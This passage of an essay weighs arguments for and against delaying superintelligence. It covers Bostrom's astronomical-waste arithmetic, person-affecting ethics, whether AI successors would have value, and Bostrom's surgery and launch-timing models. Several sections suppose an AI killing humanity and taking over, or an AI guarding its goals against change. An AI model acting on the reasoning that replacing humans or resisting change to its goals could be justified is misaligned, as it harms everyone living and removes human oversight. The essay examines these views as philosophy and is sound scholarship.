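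Nielsen admires d/acc but thinks it overlooks financial incentives. Safety is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Telling engineers that defence is noble won't change what investors fund. Buterin has since worked on new ways to pay for public goods, but these methods would have to compete with the fortunes available for building more powerful AI.

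It can also be hard to say which technologies are defensive. Many countries call their nuclear weapons defensive. Wei Dai suspects that AI favours the attacker in at least one important area, manipulation. Training an AI to change someone's mind is straightforward, because the trainer can measure whether the mind changed. Training one to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because somebody must first decide which changes of mind are improvements. He similarly expects AI to speed up science more than philosophy, because science has answers that a trainer can check. People might then have powerful new tools well before they work out how to use them wisely.

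Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, no filter or firewall will be enough, and he thinks the only protection is for nobody to learn them. That would mean restricting some kinds of research everywhere, including research by AIs, and someone would need the authority to do it.

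## Fourth argument: people alive today count heavily

Two people who agree on the risk of catastrophe and on how much a delay would lower it can still disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile if they count different people. Possible future lives count under the impersonal view but mostly don't under the person-affecting view.

Some accelerationists say that we owe nothing to people who might never exist. Others are willing to count them, but point out that an AI civilisation could also be full of valuable lives, even if it replaced ours.

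### Ten million years for one percentage point

Both groups are answering an argument from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with energy going to waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power computers doing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

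10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling those stars costs 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he gives a lower estimate of ten billion biological humans per star, or 10²³ in all. Even then, each second of delay costs more than ten trillion lives.

This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. A delay of a few years takes a sliver off a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction takes all of it. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. (By existential risk he means the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.)

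He doesn't spell out the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the future lasts a billion years, every year of it is equally valuable, and a delay of D years raises humanity's chance of survival from 89 to 90 per cent. The delay breaks even when

0.89 × 1,000,000,000 = 0.90 × (1,000,000,000 − D),

which gives a D of about 11 million years. The number of people per year doesn't appear because it cancels out, so the result depends on how long the future lasts and not on how crowded it is. By the same sum, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion.

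The figure also depends on treating a happy year in the distant future as equal in value to one now. If we discount the future by 1 per cent a year, as an economist might, one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of only about 13 months. Bostrom thinks his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but the figure of ten million years could not hold at that rate. Utilitarians usually reject discounting well-being because pain hurts as much in one century as in another. They can't so easily reject discounting for the chance that humanity will die out anyway from some other cause.

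Although Bostrom's title refers to the cost of delay, people who cite him usually mean the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* explains. That loss would be far greater than anything that could happen to people alive today. If 10²³ people lived at a time for a billion years, there would be about 10³⁰ people in total, and today's 8.2 billion would be less than one part in 10²⁰ of them. Accelerationists object that a theory which gives everyone alive so little weight can justify almost any sacrifice by them.

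### Counting only those who will exist anyway

The person-affecting view removes the astronomical numbers. The argument runs as follows.

1. An outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody.
2. Someone who never exists doesn't lose anything.
3. Extinction is therefore terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and not because later people never come into existence.
4. Delay also costs living people some of their lives, by postponing medical advances.

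If all this is right, we should weigh some eight billion lives against the lives that a delay would cost.

Bostrom examined this view in the same paper, in a part that doomers quote less often. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but he put it in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some living people might survive long enough to enjoy an enormously better and longer life, which they could lose through either extinction or delay. He concluded that a total utilitarian, who adds up all well-being regardless of who has it, should always choose safety over speed. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) tries to find that balance.

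Matthew Barnett takes a similar position in the comments under Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), where he describes unborn people as "merely potential" because our choices decide whether they will exist. But in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he accepts that waiting a year would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not wait a decade for one percentage point, though Bostrom's arithmetic would justify both delays.

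### Problems with leaving out possible people

Suppose that a rush to superintelligence leaves a few companies in permanent control, and that people in 2150 are poorer and less free than people would have been under a slower policy. Hardly any of them would have existed under the slower policy, because it would have changed who met whom and when couples conceived, and so which sperm fertilised which eggs. Although it seems obvious that the rush harmed them, those who would never have lived without it can't say that it made them worse off if their lives are still worth living.

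Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that on the person-affecting view our influence on who will exist gives us "no general moral reasons for action". An accelerationist can accept this too, but then he can't argue against delay by saying that AI will enrich our great-grandchildren. If AI came later, they would be different people, so on his view the delay would not deprive them of anything.

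A milder version of the view avoids the problem by requiring only that whoever is alive in 2150 be as well off as possible, not that anyone be alive then. This gives us a reason to avoid a bad future, but still no reason to prefer a good future to an empty one.

Suffering is a harder case for the view that possible people have no claims. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive this month would live for a few years in constant pain. Nearly everyone thinks they should wait. But on that view, the child's pain is no reason to wait, and it isn't wrong to set up a future full of torture as long as the victims don't exist yet.

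Many defenders of the view therefore adopt an asymmetry. A possible person's happiness is no reason to create her, but her misery is a reason not to. This gives the right answer about the couple, but it can weaken the case for acceleration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hurried transition to superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of producing a trillion suffering digital minds and a 99 per cent chance of producing far more happy ones. Under the asymmetry, the happy minds don't count in favour of hurrying, but the suffering ones count against it as ten billion miserable lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. If a delay would make the suffering outcome much less likely, someone who accepts the asymmetry has a very strong reason to wait.

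Any long human future will contain some miserable lives. If the happy ones can't make up for them, as the asymmetry implies, peaceful extinction looks like an improvement. Few people on either side of the dispute would accept that.

Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so if AI kills everyone in ten years, more than a billion of the victims will be children who don't exist yet. It would be absurd to leave them out. But a change in AI policy now would affect which children people conceive, so whether these particular children ever exist depends on what we choose. The natural reason to count them anyway is that failing to create someone is very different from creating her and then letting her be killed.

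If we count everyone alive at the time, rather than only people alive today, a catastrophe in ten years would kill about nine billion people instead of eight. That is a small difference, although the children born in those ten years would lose the most years of life. The difference would be much larger for a catastrophe in 2075, because most of the victims haven't been born yet.

### The wish that humanity should continue

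Living people also care about what happens after they die. If a virus made everyone infertile but did no other harm, humanity would die out peacefully over the next century. Most people would find this dreadful, even if they expected to live out their own lives in comfort. Their wish for humanity to continue matters even on a person-affecting view, because they already exist.

It is hard to say how strong the wish is. In a comment on Grace's post, Barnett argues that people's behaviour doesn't suggest much concern, since governments run up debts, households save little, birth rates are falling, and societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replies that the same test would show that people hardly mind dying of old age, since societies invest even less in preventing that. Behaviour is also poor evidence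 here because a household that saved half its income for the year 2300 wouldn't noticeably improve humanity's chances of getting there.

Surveys give Barnett some support. When the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people about extinction in the plainest terms, most did not regard it as uniquely bad. Accelerationists also offer a thought experiment with two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred wonderful years, after which humanity dies painlessly and intelligent aliens take over Earth. In the second, everyone alive gets two years of misery and a painful death, after which new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first, but this shows only that they care more about a century of happiness than about the species. A fairer test would give the living the same hundred years in both futures and vary only whether anyone comes after them.

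Even a strong wish for humanity to survive could tip a close decision but couldn't justify the ten-million-year delay that Bostrom's numbers imply. If the average person values humanity's survival a tenth as much as her own life, extinction is 10 per cent worse than the deaths alone. If she values it as much as her own life, extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone.

### The asteroid comparison

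An accelerationist can also accept the impersonal view, count every possible life, and still deny that Bostrom's argument applies to AI.

Suppose a giant asteroid is heading for Earth. If it hits, it will kill all eight billion people, and complex life may never evolve on the planet again. Nobody from Earth will then settle the galaxy. Deflecting the asteroid therefore saves the people alive now and makes the enormous future that Bostrom describes more likely.

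Suppose that AI kills all eight billion people. The AI systems would still be there, along with the world's factories, power stations and scientific knowledge. The systems would presumably build a civilisation of their own, which might eventually spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He accepts that it would be as bad as the asteroid for the people alive at the time. But because the universe would not be empty afterwards, he thinks we should compare the danger to those eight billion people with what AI could do for them.

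A related essay on the Effective Altruism Forum concludes that the usual case for delay isn't utilitarian. A utilitarian should care about well-being wherever it occurs. If supporters of delay treat the end of *Homo sapiens* as the end of all value, without showing that AIs would lead worse lives, they seem to be favouring their own species, as a nationalist favours his own country. After all, every human generation dies and leaves the world to others.

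The comparison with generations leaves out that children usually outlive their parents without killing them, and that parents pass on their genes, language and much of what they care about. Many doomers would be happy to be succeeded by simulated humans with no genes, so they can't be attached only to human biology. They may believe that people's descendants, biological or not, are more likely to make something good of the universe than an AI that killed everyone.

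Barnett also describes Bostrom's argument as one about losing all intelligent life. But Bostrom defines existential risk more widely, to include events that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. A civilisation of AIs that never felt anything, or that spent eternity making paperclips, could fit that description. So the asteroid comparison doesn't refute Bostrom by itself, because it leaves open how good an AI civilisation would be.

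If an AI future is worth a fraction *k* of a human one, lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point is worth a delay of roughly (1 − *k*) × 10 million years.

- If *k* is 0, the AI future is worthless and Bostrom's figure stands.
- If *k* is 0.5, the figure is about five million years.
- If *k* is 0.999, it is still about ten thousand years.
- If *k* is exactly 1, the impersonal reason for delay disappears, and only the interests of the living remain.
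- If *k* is above 1, a strict total utilitarian should prefer the AIs.

So to answer Bostrom, someone who fully accepts the impersonal view has to show that AI lives would on average be at least nearly as valuable as the human alternative, not just that they would have some value.

Barnett's side could answer that nobody knows *k*, and that it is as likely to be high as low, so we should suspend judgement. But not knowing *k* doesn't make its average 1. The average is 1.25 if an AI future is equally likely to be twice as good as a human one or half as good, and 0.5 if it is equally likely to be just as good or worthless. We need reasons for thinking that AIs would live well or badly.

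### Would AI successors be conscious?

Many utilitarians think that only conscious experiences, such as pleasure and pain, matter. On this view, AIs without such experiences could fill the galaxy with machinery and add nothing of value. Bostrom has compared a rich world that nobody is there to enjoy to a Disneyland without children.

Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion, because it assumes brains have some special quality that computers can't reproduce. Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. On this view, nothing rules out a conscious computer. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people has already assumed that such people are possible.

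But functionalism doesn't imply that every intelligent system is conscious. A faithful simulation of a human brain does what a brain does, whereas a superintelligence might plan and solve problems in an entirely different way. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings we know of, and they are conscious, but one example isn't enough to show that intelligence and consciousness always go together. Nate Soares of MIRI has guessed that a takeover would most likely leave a universe with little or no conscious experience.

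Barnett thinks an AI can have moral value without being conscious in the usual sense. Under Grace's post, he describes himself as an illusionist, someone who thinks that consciousness as people ordinarily imagine it is an illusion. He is also roughly a preference utilitarian, which means he judges an outcome by how far it gives beings what they want. He therefore attributes moral value to an AI if it is a complex agent that makes long-term plans in the real world, even if what it wants looks bizarre or meaningless to us.

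This position is consistent but unusual. Someone who thinks a being must be able to feel something before it can matter has no reason to accept it.

### Would their goals be worth anything?

Greenblatt replies that even a preference utilitarian who could find some good in a universe full of paperclips should still have strong preferences between possible futures, because the futures could differ in value by many orders of magnitude. If one vast AI owned everything and wanted only paperclips, the universe would contain a single satisfied being. The same resources could support 10²³ people with lives and projects of their own. Unless the AI's wish counts for nearly as much as all of theirs combined, its future is a tiny fraction as good.

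For someone who values pleasure, an AI civilisation could be worse than no civilisation at all. An AI that expanded through space would probably make countless copies of itself or build simpler systems to do the work. If those systems could suffer and the AI didn't care, their suffering could continue for as long as it was useful to the AI.

Barnett answers that we shouldn't imagine AIs with random goals, because developers train them on human writing and shape them by human methods. That is a fair point about AIs in general. However, the AIs in question are the ones that killed everybody, and those are unlikely to be typical. Suppose that half of all possible superintelligences care about other beings and half don't. If the caring ones would wipe out humanity 1 per cent of the time and the uncaring ones 20 per cent of the time, then after a takeover the chance that we had built an uncaring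 one would be

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but the direction is hard to dispute. Killing eight billion people who want to live is a bad sign in a successor, particularly to a preference utilitarian. The sign is less bad if the AIs take control without killing anyone, or if people willingly hand it to them, so the case for AI successors is most plausible when the takeover is least violent.

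### Impartiality is not indifference

Impartial people don't favour a being merely because of its species, but they can still care who inherits the universe. An impartial employer ignores where applicants come from but cares a great deal which of them can do the job.

An impartial person who doesn't know whether AIs would be good successors also has a reason to wait and find out. Suppose that an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one. Letting AIs replace us now gives an average value of 1, the same as keeping humans in charge for ever. But if people could first learn which kind of AI they had built, and would hand over control only to the good kind, the average would be

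0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

On the impersonal view, each year of waiting loses only about a billionth of the future, so even a small chance of learning the answer would justify waiting many years. Humans who are still in charge can also give way to AIs later, but they can't regain their place if they go extinct.

Accelerationists can object that humans might use the delay to secure permanent control, shutting out successors better than themselves. This risk is real and removes the benefit of waiting in this example, but it makes waiting worse than being replaced only if AIs are better than humans on average.

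Barnett also objects more generally that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. Experts can't agree on what housing rules will do over the next thirty years, and no one would start a disastrous war because of a calculation that it would bring great benefits in the year one billion. If AIs will run the world eventually, a delay might only postpone their arrival and change nothing after that. To justify a delay on the impersonal view, doomers would have to show that it permanently improves the path of history.

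Extinction is an exception to this scepticism about prediction. We don't know what people will be doing in a million years, but we can be sure there will be no people then if everyone dies this century. What AIs would do after replacing us is much harder to foresee, so Barnett's objection has more force there. The objection would be weaker if the first superintelligences could fix their goals permanently. Human societies change partly because the old die and the young disagree with them, whereas an AI could copy itself exactly and guard its goals against change. What people did before building such an AI might then matter for a very long time.

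### Someone unsure between the two views

Few people are certain that possible lives count fully or that they don't count at all. One way to handle the uncertainty is to measure the stakes on both views in lives and weight each view by how likely it seems. But the view that counts far more lives then dominates the decision. If 10³⁰ future lives are at stake, even a 1 per cent chance that they matter is equivalent to 10²⁸ lives, which far outweighs the interests of everyone alive today. Someone 99 per cent convinced of the person-affecting view would then have to act almost exactly like Bostrom's total utilitarian. That seems wrong, and it isn't clear that a life counted on one theory is the same unit as a life counted on the other.

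Another way to weigh the two views is to imagine a parliament in which each has seats in proportion to its plausibility. Under each view, the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, so neither view can win just because its numbers are larger. Suppose there are three options: no delay, a one-year delay that lowers the risk by two percentage points, and a ten-year delay that lowers it by five. Suppose also that, for the living, a year of delay is as bad as one percentage point of risk. If only the living count, the short delay has a net benefit of one point and the long delay a net loss of five. On the impersonal view, the years hardly matter, so more safety is always better.

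| Option | Person-affecting score | Impersonal score | Average, with equal seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 |
| One year | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Ten years | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The one-year delay wins when the views have equal seats, and the ten-year delay wins only if the impersonal view has more than 62.5 per cent of them. The exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously, since adding a fourth option could move it. But the result is sensible, because someone divided between the views should support delays that add a lot of safety per year and become more reluctant as the delay grows and each extra year adds less.

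Some people do something like this by instinct. In the discussion under Grace's post, people estimated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to avoid one year of delay. Logan Riggs's estimate counts only people now alive. The others tried to describe ordinary morality, what society would endorse, or their own values. The last row adds the figure from Bostrom's reasoning, for a future of a billion years.

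| Whose estimate | Risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Riggs, counting only the living | about 1 per cent |
| Barnett, on common sense | closer to 1 per cent than to 0.1 |
| Greenblatt, on common sense | about 0.1 per cent |
| Oliver Habryka, on what society would endorse | about 0.01 per cent |
| Greenblatt's own values, ignoring non-AI dangers | about 0.002 per cent |
| Bostrom's reasoning | about 0.0000001 per cent |

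Greenblatt's own figure is hundreds of times lower than Riggs's, so he gives substantial weight to something besides people alive today. But it is about 20,000 times higher than the figure that follows from Bostrom's reasoning. Most reasonable disagreement seems to lie between Riggs's figure and Bostrom's.

These differences matter only for some delays. A one-year delay that lowered the risk by two percentage points would pass every test in the table, while one that lowered it by 0.05 points would pass Habryka's test but not Barnett's or Riggs's. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 per cent, so if a one-year delay removed a quarter of that danger, its benefits would roughly equal its harms, even counting only people alive today. He opposes a one-year delay mainly because he doubts it would reduce the danger by nearly that much. He told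 Greenblatt he suspected that this factual question was their main disagreement.

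## Fifth argument: each of us is going to die

Accelerationists base this argument on the fact that nearly everyone alive today will die within a century even if AI never harms anyone. Someone who considers only people alive today still has to decide how much danger to accept for the chance of a longer life.

1. Without a medical revolution, ageing and disease will kill almost everyone now alive.
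2. An aligned superintelligence would probably bring such a revolution.
3. Nothing else is likely to bring one in time for most of us.
4. People should therefore weigh the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe against the risk of dying while they wait.

Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

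### Surgery for a fatal illness

Some doomers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison, because a healthy person who plays Russian roulette gains nothing by surviving. A patient with severe heart disease might live for several months without an operation, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. He could die during the operation, but if it works he gains years of better health.

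His first model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007) before an accident or something else killed them. If the launch has a probability P of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

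(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any P below 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

P < 1 − (years left without AI × their quality) ÷ (years left after success × their quality).

If life after success were 35 times as long and also twice as good, the limit would rise to nearly 99 per cent. If success added only 20 years and left the quality of life unchanged, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The highest limits therefore depend on an extreme medical forecast, although even 33 per cent is far more risk than most people would call acceptable.

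The 97 per cent limit compares launching today with never launching, so it doesn't show that launching today is better than launching later. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent now. Launching today gives an average of 700 years of life, compared with 40 for never launching. But if safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, launching after about nine years raises the average to about 910, even after accounting for the people who die in the meantime.

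Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk, or at any other level of risk, and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He considers only the interests of existing people, leaving out future generations and more unusual questions such as the moral status of digital minds. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't defend this viewpoint as the correct one. He does endorse the surgery comparison. His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach advanced AI quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully.

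In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as a mere calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first and leaving the one about future generations for later. Philosophers often explore views they don't hold, and Bostrom does state the restriction in his title. But a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily forget that restriction.

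### When waiting another year pays

Suppose someone has a chance h of dying in the next year, the risk of catastrophe at launch is P, and a successful launch would give people L more years. Launching now is worth (1 − P) × L years to this person. Waiting a year has three effects.

- Safety research lowers the risk by some amount d, which is worth d × L years.
- The person gets to live through the year, which is worth about one year.
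- The person may die before the launch, which loses h × (1 − P) × L years. The loss includes the factor (1 − P) because the launch might have failed anyway.

Waiting pays if the two gains together exceed the loss. Dividing by L gives the rule that another year is worthwhile when

d > h × (1 − P) − 1/L.

(This ignores the product of h and d, which is tiny.) With L at 1,400 years, the last term is only 0.07 percentage points, so people should keep waiting roughly until the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe is no longer larger than their yearly chance of dying.

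In the table, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. The table compares the next year's fall with the fall needed to justify waiting, first at an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent and then at 0.8 per cent.

| Years waited | Risk at launch | Fall over the next year | Fall needed if h = 2.5% | Fall needed if h = 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 points | 1.2 | 0.3 |
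| 5 | 30% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 19% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 6% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

At the higher death rate, people should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19 per cent. At the lower rate, they should wait almost 20 years, until the risk is between 6 and 7 per cent.

These figures are simple arithmetic from the rule, and the exact formula in Appendix A of Bostrom's paper confirms them. If the starting risk is P₀ and r is the continuous rate at which it falls (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year), the best waiting time is

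(1/r) × ln[P₀ × (h + r) ÷ (h − 1/L)].

This gives 9.4 years and a risk of 18.6 per cent for the higher death rate, and 19.5 years and 6.4 per cent for the lower one.

The exact date matters less than a reader might think from these decimals. At the higher death rate, launching after 5 years or after 15 would give people an average of about 875 years, only 4 per cent less than launching on the best date would.

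The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be about four years, because most of the risk would soon be gone. If it removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best choice under the formula would be to launch at once, even at a risk of 50 per cent, because people would be dying faster than the danger was falling.

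Häggström objects that in some of Bostrom's results, launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95 per cent. In this basic timing model, that happens only if safety research removes less than about 0.06 per cent of the risk each year. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, anyone who thinks the risk is enormous but that research can reduce it has a reason to wait. If research makes no progress, waiting is better in the model only when the risk is above about 97 per cent, and it is then best never to launch.

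### Which death rate to use

The higher death rate comes from Bostrom's assumption that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of dying every year, so one in 40 dies annually. With a population of 8.2 billion, this would mean 205 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the population.

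Both figures can be right because people's risk of dying rises as they age. Most people alive are fairly young and unlikely to die soon. If their death rate stayed at 0.8 per cent a year, they would have an average of 125 years left. The lower rate is therefore about right for a delay of a few years, but too low for a delay of several decades.

A death rate that rises with age gives an answer in between. Suppose the death rate of people now alive starts at 0.8 per cent a year and is multiplied by 1.03 each year. They would have about 43 years left on average, which is close to the real figure. In the worked example, they should launch after about 15 years, when the risk is about 10 per cent. Their death rate would by then have risen to 1.25 per cent a year.

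This calculation counts only people alive today. If people repeated it every year, counting everyone alive at the time, babies would keep replacing the old and the death rate would stay closer to 0.8 per cent, so the best wait would again be nearly 20 years.

One of Bostrom's critics suspected that repeating such calculations would postpone the launch for ever, because each one would give the same number of extra years to wait. That would happen only if the risk stopped falling. After a year of progress, the risk would be 45 per cent instead of 50, and the remaining wait would be about a year shorter.

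The answer also depends on whose survival is at stake. Binder (2021) made an earlier calculation of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people should accept an even higher risk, because an individual is far more likely to die in the next year than humanity is to go extinct. If the background risk to humanity were 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure), a planner in the worked example who cared only about the survival of the species would wait almost 38 years and launch at a risk of about 0.9 per cent.

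Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a new technique lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 15. Someone planning for all of humanity would still wait, but a company head who wanted to live to see the cures might now decide to launch.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

So far, every year of life has counted equally, whenever someone lives it. Bostrom also tries a 3 per cent discount, so that each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before. The prospect of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and the prospect of 40 years about 18. In the now-or-never model, this reduces the limit on acceptable risk from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Few people think about their own lives this way, though. A 30-year-old who did would value being alive at 60 only about 40 per cent as much as being alive now.

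If life after success is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry. A large enough gain in quality also reverses the effect of discounting. Discounting otherwise favors delay, because impatient people care more about keeping the life they have and less about distant centuries, but now it favors speed because they want the better life to begin sooner.

However large the improvement, some risks are still too high to take. In the worked example, even if life after success were infinitely good, someone with a 3 per cent discount rate should wait more than three years, until the risk fell to about 34 per cent, because waiting would improve their chance of reaching that life.

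Finally, people may be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this caution by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a medium value from health economics. Someone with these preferences would take the coin flip only if heads multiplied their remaining years by at least two and a half.

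The next table applies the formulas in his appendices to the worked example, with 2.5 per cent of people dying each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Add a 3 per cent discount | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People are moderately cautious | about 8.5 years | about 21% |

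None of these changes raises the best wait from nine years to fifty. But all four rows rest on the assumption that success brings lives of 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, the best wait rises from about 9 years to almost 20, even without discounting, better lives or caution, and the risk at launch falls to about 6 per cent. Someone who wants to resist the conclusion should therefore first dispute how much longer success would let people live.

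### Could AI end ageing?

Bostrom imagines treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, kill every tumour cell without side effects and restore worn joints and arteries. He thinks these become realistic once superintelligence guides medical research. The 1,400-year figure is calculated by assuming that medicine stops ageing and people go on dying at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and isn't a forecast from laboratory results.

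Biology gives some reason to think people could live much longer. Bowhead whales, which are also mammals, can live for more than 200 years. In naked mole-rats, the risk of death hardly seems to rise with age. Researchers have also lengthened the lives of mice with drugs and strict diets. But nobody has reversed ageing in a person, and nobody is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

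AI already helps with the early stages of medical research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most known proteins, which can help researchers choose what a drug should target. However, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail, often because they are ineffective or harmful. Better-designed drugs could succeed more often, but a treatment for ageing might still need decades of trials.

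Past progress suggests a more modest gain. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines a century of scientific progress in a decade. A 65-year-old American could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and can expect about 19 more today. If AI repeated that century of progress at ten times the speed, old people would gain several years. To argue that they would gain centuries, accelerationists have to claim that superintelligence would do something medicine has never done, not just speed up its usual progress.

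Accelerationists can reply that they don't need to be sure. Suppose a successful launch has a one-in-ten chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and that otherwise people live for the usual 40 years. The average is then 176 years, so in the now-or-never model a launch still raises life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent. The arithmetic is valid, but the 1,400-year figure dominates the result. Someone who doubts the model isn't being irrational if he refuses to let a small chance of living over a thousand years outweigh everything he knows about ordinary life.

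The best time to launch depends much more on the size of the medical gain than on how quickly it arrives. In Bostrom's model, mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds, which is unrealistic. But if the cures took another 20 years to arrive, the best delay before launch in the worked example would grow by only about two months. Some people would die before the cures came even if the launch happened today, but a year's delay would still postpone the cures by a year for everyone else.

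### Medicine without superintelligence

People may also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case they could have both the cures and a long delay. Bostrom agrees that this would change his results considerably. He writes that if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, we might prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years. The death rate would stay at today's level for the first five years and be about a tenth of that for the other 45, so about as many people would die during the whole wait as would die in nine and a half years at present.

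DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom models different speeds of safety progress, discount rates and degrees of caution in detail, but he treats a longevity breakthrough only as a variation on the main results. DaystarEld therefore thinks the paper reflects the interests of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family" more than those of existing people in general.

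The gibe is unfair to Bostrom's section on how people's interests differ, but the missing estimate matters because treatments could make a difference without ending ageing. If better drugs halved the death rate from 2.5 per cent to 1.25 per cent, the best wait in the worked example would grow from about 9 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to 10 per cent.

Some of those drugs could come from AI. A system built to design medicines doesn't need to be able to run companies, persuade politicians or break into computers. So a ban on superintelligence could in principle still allow medical AI, and the people waiting would lose only the cures that narrower systems couldn't find. Bostrom told his critics that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also thinks new medicines would need long trials and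 more time to reach most of the world, so a delay of two or three years would probably end before they saved many lives.

Some of Bostrom's critics favour cryonics, preserving a body or brain at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. If it worked, people who died during a delay might still benefit from superintelligence, so waiting would be less deadly. Nobody has revived a preserved person, but Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve enough of the brain. He also points out that hardly anyone uses them.

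If everyone who died were cryonically preserved and had a 20 per cent chance of revival, the death rate would in effect fall from 2.5 per cent to 2, and the best wait would grow by about two years. If only one person in a thousand signed up, cryonics would barely change the best launch date for everyone, though it might matter a great deal to that person. Cryonics also has a moral advantage over an early launch, because a person who chooses it risks only their own life.

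### Death from ageing and death from AI

Barnett makes a simpler comparison, which assumes that AI medicine could have saved the people who die during a delay, but not that they would live for 1,400 years. Suppose AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would lower each person's risk of being killed by AI by 1 percentage point. But about 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 680 million over the decade, which is 8.3 per cent of everyone alive. Even if a two-year pause halved the risk, more people would die during it than it would be expected to save, since about 1.7 per cent of people would die in those two years.

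The comparison assumes that AI would have prevented every death during the pause, and that each of these deaths counts the same as a death in an AI catastrophe. Barnett defends the second assumption by supposing that AI would greatly lengthen people's lives, so an 80-year-old who just misses the cures loses about as much as a child would. If medical advances add fewer years, the result can change.

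Suppose the cures would give each dying person only ten more years. A two-year pause would then lose about 1.4 billion years of life (136 million people × 10 years). By lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 82 million people on average, each with 50 years left once the cures arrive, or about 4.1 billion years. The two-year pause would now save about three times as many years as it loses. The ten-year pause would still lose more than it saves, 6.8 billion years against the same 4.1 billion.

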